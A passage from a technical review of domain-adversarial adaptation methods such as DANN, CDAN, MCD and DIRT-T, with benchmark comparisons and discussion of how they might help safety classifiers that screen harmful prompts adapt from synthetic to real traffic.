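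$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\; \bar L_y^{S}(\theta+\epsilon) \;-\; \lambda\left(\bar L_d^{S} + \bar L_d^{T}\right).$$

The domain classifier still minimizes the domain loss, as in DANN. For example, if the label loss is $\tfrac12 k\theta^2$ for a single parameter $\theta$, its minimum value is 0 for any curvature $k$, but its highest value within $\rho$ of the minimum is $\tfrac12 k\rho^2$. SDAT minimizes this highest value, which steers training toward minima with low curvature. Each update needs one extra gradient. SDAT moves the parameters by $\rho$ in the direction that raises the label loss fastest, computes the gradient of the label loss there, and applies it at the original point.

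Smoothing the domain loss as well can reduce accuracy. In a test of adaptation from artistic images to clip art in the Office-Home dataset, accuracy was 54.3% without smoothing, 55.7% with only the label loss smoothed, 51.0% with only the domain loss smoothed, and 54.9% with both smoothed. Rangwani and colleagues argue that a smoothed domain classifier underestimates the difference between the domains.

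Rangwani and colleagues also added SDAT to DANN on four Office-Home tasks. Average accuracy rose from 57.7% to 58.7% with ResNet-50, and from 69.9% to 73.2% with a vision transformer, an image network that shares its basic architecture with language models. They suggest that transformers gain more because ordinary training leads them to sharper minima. If that also holds for text, guard models could benefit, but the best $\rho$ varied tenfold between image datasets, and Rangwani and colleagues know of no automatic way to choose it.

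### What the domain classifier receives

A domain classifier that receives only features may match the two domains as a whole without matching each class. Long, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, therefore also give it the label classifier's predictions. Their conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN) has the same objective as DANN, but the domain classifier's input is the outer product

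$$z \otimes \hat y,$$

which contains every product of one feature in $z$ and one predicted class probability in $\hat y$.

Suppose that a guard has two features. The first, $z_1$, is 2 for prompts that ask for something dangerous and 0 for others. The second, $z_2$, is 1 for formal wording and $-1$ for casual wording. Harmful prompts are formal in the source and casual in the target, and harmless prompts are the other way round. If the guard relies on the first feature, its predictions $(\hat y_1, \hat y_2)$ for harmful and harmless are right in both domains:

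| Prompt | $(z_1, z_2)$ | $(\hat y_1, \hat y_2)$ | $z_1\hat y_1$ | $z_1\hat y_2$ | $z_2\hat y_1$ | $z_2\hat y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, harmful | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Source, harmless | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Target, harmful | (2, −1) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Target, harmless | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the four kinds of prompt are equally common, the average features are $(1, 0)$ in both domains. A linear domain classifier that receives only $z$ then achieves its lowest loss by assigning a probability of 0.5 to each domain for every prompt. Placing $z$ and $\hat y$ side by side doesn't help, because the average predictions are also the same in both domains. But with the outer product, the difference $z_2\hat y_1 - z_2\hat y_2$ is 1 for every source prompt and $-1$ for every target prompt. The domain classifier can therefore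 separate the domains perfectly, and its reversed gradient pushes the extractor to discard formality, which is the right feature to discard because the remaining one works in both domains.

However, the guard could just as well have relied on formality, which also separates the source classes perfectly. It would then misclassify every target prompt. Within each predicted class, the domains would differ in the average of $z_1$, so CDAN would train the extractor to discard the dangerous content and keep the formality. This would match the domains but leave the guard's predictions wrong. CDAN therefore tends to reinforce whatever rule the label classifier has learned, and it works only if the target predictions are already mostly right.

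A domain classifier with a hidden layer could have found the same difference from the features alone. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves this in general: if the domain classifier can represent any function and both domains share one label classifier, CDAN's objective equals DANN's. The predictions add no information to the features. The domain classifier can also recover the features from the outer product, because the predicted probabilities sum to 1 (in the example, $z_2 = z_2\hat y_1 + z_2\hat y_2$). CDAN can therefore have an advantage only when the domain classifier is limited or imperfectly trained.

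Long and colleagues prove a bound for CDAN, using predicted labels in place of true ones. The bound assumes that the features are fixed in advance and that the class of domain classifiers is flexible enough to represent all the relevant disagreements. It still contains the ideal joint error $\eta$.

The outer product multiplies the number of inputs by the number of classes. For a guard with 768 features and two classes, that gives only 1,536. If the product has more than 4,096 entries, Long and colleagues compress it to $d$ entries with two random matrices that stay fixed during training:

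$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,(R_z z)\odot(R_y \hat y),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. On the Office dataset this lowered average accuracy from 87.7% to 87.0% or 86.4%, depending on the distribution of the random numbers.

CDAN+E, an optional extension of CDAN, gives more weight to examples with confident predictions, even when those predictions are wrong. The weight is $1+e^{-H}$, where $H = -\sum_k \hat y_k \ln \hat y_k$ is the entropy of the prediction. For a guard with two classes, the weight ranges from 1.5 when both classes are equally likely to 2 when the prediction is certain, so the most confident examples count at most a third more than the least confident. With 65 classes, the minimum is about 1.02, so the weighting should matter less for a guard than it did for images.

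In 2017, Long and colleagues reported an average accuracy on all twelve Office-Home tasks of 57.6% for DANN, 63.8% for CDAN and 65.8% for CDAN+E. A large part of that gain may come from details unrelated to the outer product. When Rangwani and colleagues reimplemented CDAN without the entropy weights, its average rose from 63.8% to 68.4%. They attribute the increase to a batch normalization layer in the domain classifier, which rescales its internal values for each batch. DANN also improved in their hands. The averages below, in percent, cover the four Office-Home tasks for which both papers give results:

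| Experiment | DANN | CDAN |
|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 49.9 | 54.7 |
| Rangwani and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 57.7 | 59.8 |
| Rangwani and colleagues, vision transformer | 69.9 | 68.6 |

CDAN's lead over DANN fell from 4.8 points to 2.1 with the newer code and disappeared with the transformer. Four tasks are too few to conclude that DANN is better for transformers, but the results give little reason to expect CDAN to help a transformer-based guard.

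Newer methods still use the outer product. *IDAL* (2025) builds on it to classify natural images. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) applies DANN and CDAN to sound recordings from different devices, and uses a fixed random layer to keep the domain classifier's input small.

### How to measure the difference

A domain classifier's loss depends on whether it can separate the domains, not on how far apart they are. Suppose each prompt has one feature, with value 0 for every source prompt and 5 for every target prompt. If the extractor moves the target prompts to 4, a perfect domain classifier can still separate the domains perfectly, and the extractor receives almost no gradient. *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017) uses the Wasserstein distance instead. This is the smallest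 average distance the source features would have to move for their distribution to match the target's, and in this example it falls from 5 to 4.

Trying out every way of moving the features would take too long, but there is an equivalent formula:

$$W_1(S,T) = \sup_{\|c\|_L \le 1}\; \mathbb{E}_S[c(z)] - \mathbb{E}_T[c(z)].$$

Here $c$ is any function of the features whose slope never exceeds 1. WDGRL replaces the domain classifier with a network called the critic, which learns this function and outputs an unrestricted number instead of a probability. A penalty $(\|\nabla c\|-1)^2$ keeps the critic's slope close to 1 at the source features, the target features and random points between them. For each batch, WDGRL updates the critic several times, then updates the extractor and label classifier once to reduce the label loss plus $\lambda$ times the estimated distance.

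The distance leads to a bound because moving features a short way can change a smooth classifier's output only a little. Suppose that no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ changes its output by more than $K$ per unit of distance. The disagreement between two classifiers then changes by at most $2K$ per unit, so average disagreement differs between the domains by at most $2K\,W_1(S,T)$. Putting this in the proof of the standard bound gives

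$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + 2K\,W_1(S,T) + \eta,$$

with errors measured as the average gap between output and label. Shen and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. It says little about a guard that switches abruptly from harmless to harmful, because $K$ is then large. They also reported in 2017 that WDGRL outperformed earlier methods of learning domain-invariant features, the group that includes DANN, on sentiment and image datasets. Since the distance is zero only if the features match exactly, WDGRL is as vulnerable to label shift as DANN.

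Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, removed the domain classifier altogether. Their method, MCD, trains two label classifiers on the same features and measures how much they disagree about an input. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their predicted probabilities for $K$ classes, the disagreement is

$$d(p_1,p_2) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}|p_{1k}-p_{2k}|.$$

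If one guard gives a prompt a 90% chance of being harmful and the other 60%, then $d = (0.3+0.3)/2 = 0.3$. Two classifiers that both fit the source tend to disagree about inputs unlike anything in it. Each batch involves three steps:

1. Train the extractor and both classifiers on the source labels.
2. Freeze the extractor. Train the classifiers to disagree on the target as much as possible while still classifying the source correctly.
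3. Freeze the classifiers. Train the extractor to reduce their disagreement on the target, repeating this a set number of times.

Target features then move towards regions where the source examples make the two classifiers agree. They don't have to fill those regions in the same proportions as the source, so MCD's objective can reach zero even if attacks are common in the source and rare in the target. The lower limit on error that label shift imposes when features match exactly doesn't apply here. But the objective can also reach zero if every target attack ends up among the harmless source prompts, because the two classifiers can agree on the wrong label.

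MCD relies on the standard bound, which defines the divergence through the disagreement of two classifiers. If both classifiers are right about the source, they agree there, and only their disagreement on the target remains. The $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence is an upper bound on the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence. Saito and colleagues state the reverse, but this mistake doesn't hurt their method, because it targets the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence, the larger of the two.

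On VisDA-2017 with ResNet-101, Rangwani and colleagues list 57.4% for DANN and 71.9% for MCD. But Acuna and colleagues reached 71.7% with DANN and the smaller ResNet-50, using carefully tuned gradient descent. Although the two papers may average over the classes differently, most of MCD's apparent advantage could come from a poorly tuned DANN baseline.

The standard bound takes the worst case over all pairs of classifiers, although a developer uses only one of them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, measure the difference relative to the label classifier $h$ in use and search only for the most damaging second classifier $h'$. Their margin disparity discrepancy (MDD) is

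$$d_h(S,T) = \sup_{h'}\big[\mathrm{disp}_T(h',h) - \mathrm{disp}_S(h',h)\big],$$

where $\mathrm{disp}$ is the average disagreement with partial credit. A prompt counts fully if $h'$ prefers a different class from $h$, and not at all if $h'$ prefers the same class by a comfortable margin. It counts partly if $h'$ agrees only narrowly. This gives smoother gradients than counting outright disagreements and brings the theory closer to networks that output scores. The critic of Rosenfeld and Garg searches for a similar second classifier, but to estimate the error of a finished model instead of training one.

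Zhang and colleagues prove generalization bounds for MDD. Rangwani and colleagues list its average accuracy on Office-Home as 68.1% and DANN's as 57.6%. They use the same low DANN figure as Long and colleagues, so the comparison probably overstates MDD's gain over DANN.

*f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021) brings several of these measures into one family. An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of their densities, and a convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1)=0$ determines how much each ratio counts. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is one example. Restated in the 2022 paper by Acuna and colleagues, the measure and its bound are

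$$
\begin{aligned}
D_h(S,T) &= \sup_{h'}\Big|\mathbb{E}_S[\ell(h,h')] - \mathbb{E}_T[\phi^*(\ell(h,h'))]\Big|, \\
R_T(h) &\le R_S(h) + D_h(S,T) + \eta,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\ell$ measures disagreement and $\phi^*(t) = \sup_u\,[ut-\phi(u)]$. The proof needs only one new step. Setting $u=1$ shows that $\phi^*(t)\ge t$, so disagreement on the target is at most $\mathbb{E}_T[\phi^*(\ell)]$, which exceeds disagreement on the source by at most $D_h$. The rest follows the standard proof.

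For the Pearson divergence, $\phi(u) = (u-1)^2$ and $\phi^*(t) = t + t^2/4$, so each full disagreement on the target counts as 1.25. If $h'$ disagrees with a guard on 2% of source prompts and 15% of target prompts, this pair contributes $|0.02 - 1.25\times0.15| = 0.1675$, whereas the plain difference is 0.13. Other choices of $\phi$ and $\ell$ give the objectives of DANN, MCD and MDD.

The resulting method, f-DAL, reached 68.5% on Office-Home in 2021, 0.4 points more than MDD. Acuna and colleagues also combined f-DAL with another alignment technique, and switching to a Runge-Kutta solver raised the combined method's accuracy on VisDA-2017 from 72.9% to 76.4%. This was a larger gain than changing the divergence had produced on Office-Home. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) proposes an improved version of the framework.

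Like the standard bound, all of these contain $\eta$, and so does the one that Rangwani and colleagues prove for SDAT.

### Losses that use the shape of the target data

Unlabelled target data can also help place the boundary between classes. Under the *cluster assumption*, which is also part of Wu and colleagues' guarantee, examples fall into separate clusters, each with a single label, so a good boundary runs through the empty space between clusters. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) adds this assumption to DANN in a method called VADA.

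VADA keeps DANN's objective and adds two losses on the target:

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{ent}} &= -\,\mathbb{E}_T\Big[\sum_k h_k(x)\ln h_k(x)\Big], \\
L_{\text{vat}} &= \mathbb{E}_T\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h(x)\,\|\,h(x+r)\big)\Big],
\end{aligned}
$$

where $h_k(x)$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The entropy loss penalizes uncertain predictions. A guard that gives a prompt a 50% chance of being harmful has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 99% has a loss of 0.06. Because predictions are uncertain near the boundary, this pushes the boundary away from target examples.

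A flexible network could lower the entropy loss by changing its predictions abruptly between neighbouring examples. The other loss, called virtual adversarial training, prevents this. For each example, it searches for the small change $r$ to the input that alters the prediction most, then trains the network to give the same prediction with and without $r$. This resembles training on adversarial examples but needs no labels. Words can't change by a small amount, so a text classifier would need to add $r$ to the vectors that represent them.

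VADA still looks for one classifier that works in both domains. *Unsupervised Domain Adversarial Self-Calibration for Electromyographic-based Gesture Recognition* (2019), a paper on recognizing hand gestures from muscle signals, calls such methods conservative. If $\eta$ is large, the best classifier for the target has to give up accuracy on the source.

The second method in the 2018 paper, DIRT-T, starts with the finished VADA classifier and no longer uses the source labels. It repeatedly updates the classifier to reduce the two target losses, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous version, which serves as the teacher. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes the improvement over VADA as slight.

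DIRT-T can move a boundary that cuts through a cluster, but if VADA has put a whole cluster in the wrong class, minimizing the target losses makes the classifier more confident in the mistake instead of correcting it. A guard can also reduce both losses to almost zero by confidently labeling all traffic harmless if attacks make up only 1% of traffic and don't form their own clusters. The penalty for moving away from the teacher only slows this down.

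Losses on target predictions can help without adversarial alignment. Minimum class confusion (MCC), from 2020, penalizes a network for spreading its target predictions over pairs of classes. In Rangwani and colleagues' table for VisDA-2017, MCC alone reached 78.8% with ResNet-101, while CDAN as Long and colleagues published it reached 73.9%. Adding MCC to the newer CDAN code raised accuracy from 80.6% to 83.6%, and adding SDAT's smoothing raised it to 84.3%. With a vision transformer, the combination of CDAN, MCC and SDAT reached 89.8%, one of the highest results among these methods. The network, the confusion loss and the smoothing each contributed to that result, so it is weak evidence about domain classifiers.

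### Assumptions and costs

Every method here except DIRT-T, which stops using the source data, needs a small ideal joint error. The table lists each method's other assumptions and the computation it adds to DANN. With all of these methods, the trained classifier takes about as long to run as an ordinary one.

| Method | Change to DANN | Further assumption | Added cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
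| ADDA | A separate extractor for each domain, trained in stages | Target examples start nearest to the right source class | A second extractor |
| Runge-Kutta solver | Averages two gradients for each step | Training gets close to a good equilibrium | Up to twice the time per step |
| SDAT | Looks for a flat minimum of the source label loss | Flat minima on the source also help on the target | One more gradient per step, and $\rho$ to choose |
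| CDAN | Gives the domain classifier features multiplied by predictions | Predictions on the target are mostly right | A larger domain classifier |
| WDGRL | Replaces the domain classifier with a critic that estimates distance | The label classifier's output changes gradually with the features | Several critic updates per step, and a slope penalty |
| MCD | Reduces the disagreement of two label classifiers | Where the classifiers agree on the target, they are right | A second label classifier and repeated extractor updates |
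| MDD | Compares the label classifier with its most damaging rival, using margins | None | A second label classifier in place of the domain classifier, and a margin to choose |
| f-DAL | Allows different f-divergences | None | A second label classifier in place of the domain classifier, and $\phi$ to choose |
| VADA | Keeps class boundaries away from target examples | Each target cluster has a single label | A search for the worst small change to each input |
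| DIRT-T | Refines VADA's classifier on the target alone | VADA has already labelled most clusters correctly | A further round of training |

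## Do these methods win in independent comparisons?

Researchers who propose new adaptation methods often copy the scores for DANN and ordinary training from older papers instead of rerunning them. Between 2020 and 2023, four teams reran many of the methods under the same conditions. DANN compared well with its successors, but it beat ordinary training mainly when the source and target images showed the same things in different styles. Choosing its settings without target labels could also lower accuracy by more than the method raised it.

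### Methods from twenty papers on equal terms

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, began by reviewing 49 conference papers from 2015 to 2021. The 2021 papers reported that their best method beat DANN by an average of 20.3 points on the Office-Home task where the gap was widest.

They then ran methods from 20 papers themselves, on 19 tasks: one from MNIST to MNIST-M, six between the three Office domains and twelve between the four Office-Home domains. For each method and task, they tried 100 random combinations of settings, picked the best with the help of target labels, and trained four more networks with those settings. They measured accuracy on target images held back from training. The table shows part of their results, in percent:

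| Method | MNIST → MNIST-M | Office | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.7 | 81.3 | 62.6 |
| DANN | 93.8 | 86.7 | 65.7 |
| ADDA | 84.9 | 76.2 | 59.7 |
| CDAN | 88.1 | 85.3 | 66.0 |
| MCD | 94.3 | 84.3 | 61.9 |
| VADA | 93.0 | 85.5 | 62.2 |
| Entropy loss alone | 56.4 | 85.8 | 66.7 |
| MCC | 63.1 | 87.9 | 69.8 |
| MCC with DANN | 94.3 | 88.7 | 69.6 |

ADDA, CDAN, MCD and VADA all did worse than DANN on Office, and only CDAN beat it on Office-Home, by 0.3 points. ADDA did worse than no adaptation on both datasets. The widest gap between DANN and the best method on any Office-Home task was 7.9 points, compared with 20.3 points in the literature.

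MCC and the plain entropy loss, the two methods without adversarial training, beat DANN on Office-Home. On the two digit datasets, which differ greatly in background but hardly at all in content, they added little or nothing, while DANN gained 36 points. DANN's accuracy on the digits was also 17 points higher than in the 2016 paper, which suggests that many later papers compared their methods with a poorly tuned DANN.

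Musgrave and colleagues used the same optimizer and batch size for every method, and some methods might have done better with different settings. Their accuracies are also lower than published ones for reasons unrelated to tuning. For example, they trained on 20% fewer images and tested on new target images, whereas most papers test on the images the network adapted to.

### Choosing the settings without target labels

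These scores are upper limits, because a developer without target labels can't use them to pick the best settings. For DANN, those settings are the alignment weight λ, the learning rates, the layer whose features it aligns, and when training stops. The choice of layer alone can greatly affect accuracy. When Musgrave and colleagues aligned the predicted class probabilities instead of hidden features, DANN's accuracy rose from 65.7% to 67.2% on Office-Home but fell from 93.8% to 69.1% on MNIST-M.

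DANN's own losses can't settle the choice. Accuracy on held-out source data tends to favour a small λ, because strong alignment usually costs some source accuracy. The error of the domain classifier favours a large λ, even one that destroys the information the label classifier needs. Researchers have therefore proposed other scores that a developer can compute without target labels:

- Reverse validation adapts a network from source to target and labels the target data with its predictions. It then adapts a second network in the opposite direction, from these predicted labels back to the source, and measures its accuracy on the true source labels.
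- Information maximization (IM) rewards predictions on the target that are confident one by one and varied as a group.
- Deep embedded validation (DEV) averages the loss on held-out source examples, with more weight on those that a domain classifier considers likely to come from the target.
- Soft neighbourhood density (SND) rewards target features that lie close to many other target features.

Each of them can favour a bad classifier. Reverse validation can miss a classifier that swaps the classes completely. In Zhao and colleagues' example, every target prompt gets the wrong label, but a second network trained on those labels would still label the source perfectly if it swapped the classes again.

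IM has a problem with rare classes. If $p_i$ is the vector of predicted class probabilities for target example $i$ and $H$ is entropy, the score is

$$\mathrm{IM} = H\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N p_i\Big) - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N H(p_i).$$

If 1% of traffic is attacks, a guard that classifies all of it correctly with complete confidence has an IM score of 0.056. An equally confident guard that flags half of the traffic has a score of 0.693, the highest possible for two classes, although nearly all of its flags are false alarms.

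DEV divides by the variance of its weights, so its score can become extremely large when the weights are almost equal. We should expect almost equal weights when the domain classifier receives well-aligned features. SND gives a high score to a network that maps all target examples to a single cluster, whatever their class.

Musgrave and colleagues tested IM, DEV and SND on eleven of their tasks, with 1.36 million measurements taken during training. They let each score choose the method as well as its settings and stopping point. They also discarded networks whose source accuracy was below 98% of the unadapted network's, which helped in most cases. The averages below, calculated from their results for the eleven tasks, show what remained of the achievable accuracy:

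| Score | Target accuracy of the network it chose | Best target accuracy available |
|---|---|---|
| IM | 68.7% | 82.6% |
| DEV | 67.5% | 82.4% |
| SND | 3.2% | 82.2% |
| SND, reversed | 63.8% | 82.2% |

Without adaptation, the average on the same tasks was 71.5%. The comparison is rough because that figure comes from a different part of the target data, but a developer who trusted any of these scores would probably have done better on average by not adapting. On every task, SND chose a network that did no better than guessing. Musgrave and colleagues added the reversed version after they saw that high scores went with low accuracy, which they could only know from target labels.

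The scores worked better when used only to choose settings for a given method. For DANN, choosing settings by DEV lost an average of 5.5 points compared with choosing them by target labels, while reversed SND lost 7.5 and IM lost 9.3. But DANN's gain over no adaptation was only 5.4 points on Office and 3.1 on Office-Home, so even DEV's loss was enough to cancel it. The losses also varied widely between tasks, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points for DEV, so a developer can't tell in advance whether the loss on a new task will be small.

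Few developers of these methods have had to face this problem. Of the 49 papers in the review, 35 came with official code, and in 30 of these the code selected networks by accuracy on the full set of target labels. Six papers reported using reverse validation, DEV or a similar score, but in five of them the code used target labels anyway. A later benchmark, *SKADA-Bench* (2024), evaluates methods separately with a supervised scorer, which has target labels, and with realistic unsupervised scorers, on both simulated and real datasets.

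Labelling a few target examples would solve the selection problem, but Musgrave and colleagues object that a developer with such labels should train on them. I would not take this objection too seriously for a safety team.

Such a team needs some labelled traffic anyway to test whether its guard works, and it can use the same sample to check whether λ should be zero.

### DANN without any target data

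Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had already run into the selection problem in domain generalisation. In their tests, DANN matched the features of several labelled training domains to one another and never saw the domain on which they tested it. Their test suite, DomainBed, contained nine algorithms and seven image datasets. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and test domain, and they repeated the whole study three times, which took 45,900 networks. Average accuracy depended on how they chose among the 20 settings:

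| Rule for choosing the settings | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.4% |
| Accuracy on each training domain when training leaves it out | 63.8% | 61.2% |
| Accuracy on the test domain | 68.9% | 68.2% |

Ordinary training beat DANN under all three rules, and no other algorithm beat ordinary training by more than a point. Under the rule in the top row, DANN did better than ordinary training on two of the seven datasets, by 1.2 to 1.3 points, and worse on the other five. Leaving out a training domain gave the worst choices, even though it seems the most natural way to imitate a new domain. Much of that loss comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which the relation between colour and label changes from domain to domain.

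Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that ordinary training with a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning beat the best published results on four standard datasets. On Office-Home it reached 67.5%, compared with 65.5% for the best published method. They conclude that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

These results apply to a team that trains a guard on several attack datasets and has no examples of the next attack. They don't show what DANN can do with unlabelled traffic, because it had no unlabelled target data.

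### Shifts from real applications

The WILDS benchmark collects distribution shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a new hospital. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of its datasets and tested DANN on six of them. They tuned every method without target labels, using labelled data from other shifted domains that were separate from both source and target.

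The last column of the table gives the best result among the other methods that use unlabelled data. Noisy Student trains a network on the predictions of an earlier one. SwAV learns features from unlabelled images before any training on labels, and masked language modelling does the same for text by predicting hidden words.

| What is new in the target | Measure | Ordinary training | DANN | Best other method |
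|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera locations (animal photographs) | F1 score | 32.2 | 31.9 | 32.1 (Noisy Student) |
| Years (satellite images, land use) | Accuracy in the worst region | 34.8 | 34.6 | 37.8 (Noisy Student) |
| Hospital (tissue slides) | Accuracy | 82.0 | 68.4 | 91.4 (SwAV) |
| Countries (satellite images, wealth) | Correlation | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.45 (SwAV) |
| Molecular structures | Average precision | 28.3 | 20.4 | 27.5 (Noisy Student) |
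| Reviewers (Amazon reviews) | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.9 (masked language modelling) |

DANN scored below ordinary training on all six datasets, although the differences for camera locations and land use are well within the variation between runs. The implementation is probably not at fault, because the same code beat ordinary training when Sagawa and colleagues adapted a network from photographs to sketches in DomainNet, a standard benchmark. For the animal photographs, the unlabelled images came from cameras other than the target ones, so DANN could not adapt to the target directly.

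The closest dataset to a safety task is CivilComments, a collection of 448,000 comments on online articles, labelled for toxicity. Sagawa and colleagues didn't run DANN on it because the labelled and unlabelled comments come from the same distribution, so there was no difference for alignment to remove. The challenge is to perform equally well on comments that mention different religions, races or other identities. In the worst group, accuracy was 66.6% with ordinary training, 66.9% with training on the network's own predictions, and 65.7% with further pretraining on the unlabelled comments. Even adding the true labels of the 1.5 million extra comments raised accuracy only to 69.4%, so no method for using unlabelled comments could have helped much.

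### Changing the class proportions as well

In most adaptation benchmarks, each class makes up about the same share of the source and target data. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) varied these shares by resampling the target data of 14 datasets, with settings ranging from no additional label shift to severe shift. They compared 13 methods on 560 pairs of source and target data, training more than 30,000 networks. They followed published recommendations for the settings specific to DANN and chose when to stop training by accuracy on held-out source data, neither of which requires target labels.

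The table shows accuracy for seven of the eleven image datasets, averaged over all levels of label shift:

| Dataset | Difference between source and target | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA | Computer renderings and photographs | 53.4% | 69.7% |
| Camelyon | Hospitals | 77.0% | 86.7% |
| Office-Home | Product pictures and three other styles | 59.4% | 66.1% |
| Living17 | Subtypes within each class | 69.3% | 72.1% |
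| DomainNet | Photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art | 50.5% | 51.9% |
| Nonliving26 | Subtypes within each class | 63.9% | 61.7% |
| FMoW | Years of satellite images | 69.0% | 60.1% |

Across all eleven datasets, DANN averaged 70.9%, compared with 68.9% for ordinary training and 71.4% for CDAN. It did better than ordinary training on six datasets and worse on five. FixMatch, which trains a network on its own confident predictions, had the highest average at 73.4%. DANN's gain on VisDA is partly due to a weak baseline. Ordinary training reached 58.5% on VisDA when Garg and colleagues left out the random colour and shape changes they usually applied to the training images.

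Camelyon contains the same hospital slides on which DANN lost almost 14 points in WILDS. The two studies chose the stopping point differently, and Garg and colleagues also include new slides from the source hospitals in their average. But accuracy in WILDS varied by 7 to 9 points between runs of the same method, so neither result is a reliable guide to how DANN would perform if tested again.

Averages over all levels of label shift hide the results under the most severe shift, where almost every method tended to do worse than ordinary training, including those that use no domain classifier. The importance weights proposed by Tachet des Combes and colleagues made almost no difference to DANN, which averaged 70.8% with them and 70.9% without. Tachet des Combes and colleagues had measured a gain of almost six points on Office-Home, but they had subsampled half of the source classes and reported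 the best target accuracy of each run.

Garg and colleagues got better results with two simple corrections, which work with most adaptation methods. During training, they sample equal numbers of examples from each class, using true labels for the source and the network's current predictions for the target. Afterwards, they estimate the share $\hat p_T(j)$ of each class $j$ in the target and adjust the predicted probabilities $f_j$:

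$$f'_j = \frac{\hat p_T(j)\, f_j}{\sum_k \hat p_T(k)\, f_k}.$$

The corrections often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy under large label shifts, but changed it by less than half a point when the class proportions stayed the same.

A guard would benefit less. If 1% of traffic is attacks, the adjustment turns a score of 0.9 into 0.08, but it keeps all prompts in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. A team that sets its threshold on real traffic gains nothing from the adjustment. Balanced sampling could still improve the features, but how balanced the sample is depends on the guard's precision. At the same attack rate, a guard with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate is right about only 48% of the prompts it flags, so a target sample that is half flagged and half unflagged contains 24% attacks instead of 50%. If attacks make up 0.04% of traffic, the sample contains less than 2%.

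Garg and colleagues ran DANN on the toxic comments. Accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 86.8% for ordinary training, and adjusting the predictions for the class proportions raised these figures to 88.8% and 89.1%. Because the original comments hardly differ between source and target, this is close to a test of pure label shift. Alignment lowered accuracy only slightly in that case, but the test doesn't measure whether DANN could help with a new style of abuse.

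In the same study, choosing the stopping point by source accuracy instead of target accuracy lowered performance by about 2 points on images and 8 on tables of personal and medical records. On text, the drop was about 2 points without the corrections and negligible with them.

### Where alignment has helped

DANN's most consistent gains came from pairs of domains where a single change of style affects every class in much the same way, such as new backgrounds behind digits or renderings in place of photographs. The domain classifier can then detect a difference that has little to do with the labels, and the feature extractor can remove it without losing much information about the classes. Similar class proportions also matter, because otherwise the domains differ partly in how often each label occurs.

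DANN did poorly when the target data differed in many small ways, as with satellite images from later years, or contained new subtypes of the same classes. It lost about two points on three of the four datasets with new subtypes. A safety classifier faces a similar problem when a new kind of attack appears, but the comparison is loose because these datasets contain images of animals and furniture.

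For a guard trained on synthetic attacks, the writing style of the language model that generated them is the kind of difference DANN can remove. However, the rarity of attacks in real traffic makes DANN less effective. A team could reduce this problem by taking its unlabelled data from prompts flagged by an existing filter, since more of them are attacks, but the guard would then adapt only to attacks the filter already catches.

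### Has pretraining made alignment redundant?

Most of these experiments started from networks pretrained on a large general dataset, which may be one reason for DANN's modest gains. In tests by Musgrave and colleagues, DANN added 36 points to a small network trained only on digits, but 3 to 5 points to a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The tasks also differed, so this is only weak evidence that pretraining reduces DANN's gains.

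*A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that a more modern pretrained network could outperform the best adaptation methods on older networks. Similarly, in experiments by Rangwani and colleagues that year, replacing ResNet-50 with a vision transformer raised DANN's accuracy by 12 points on four Office-Home tasks, far more than any change to the adversarial training did.

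In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues pretrained networks on unlabelled images from both domains and then fine-tuned them on source labels. These networks were competitive with strong adaptation methods, including adversarial ones, even though their features still differed between the two domains. A classifier can ignore such differences if the features keep class information separate from domain information. This separation may also explain why features learned from unlabelled reviews helped in the first DANN experiments.

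Pretraining on the target's own unlabelled data doesn't always work either. In WILDS, SwAV raised accuracy on slides from a new hospital from 82.0% to 91.4%, but on animal photographs and wealth estimates it did worse than ordinary training. Further pretraining a language model on reviews and comments gave no improvement. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen similar text, as many models behind current guards would have too. Many of their networks started from general pretraining and still did much worse on the target domains, so general pretraining had not removed the original problem.

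The networks in these four comparisons are several years old, and there is little evidence on features from newer ones. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) notes that far fewer studies have adapted DINOv2, a large image network trained without labels, than CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions. Only two of the DINOv2 studies it lists concern unsupervised domain adaptation.

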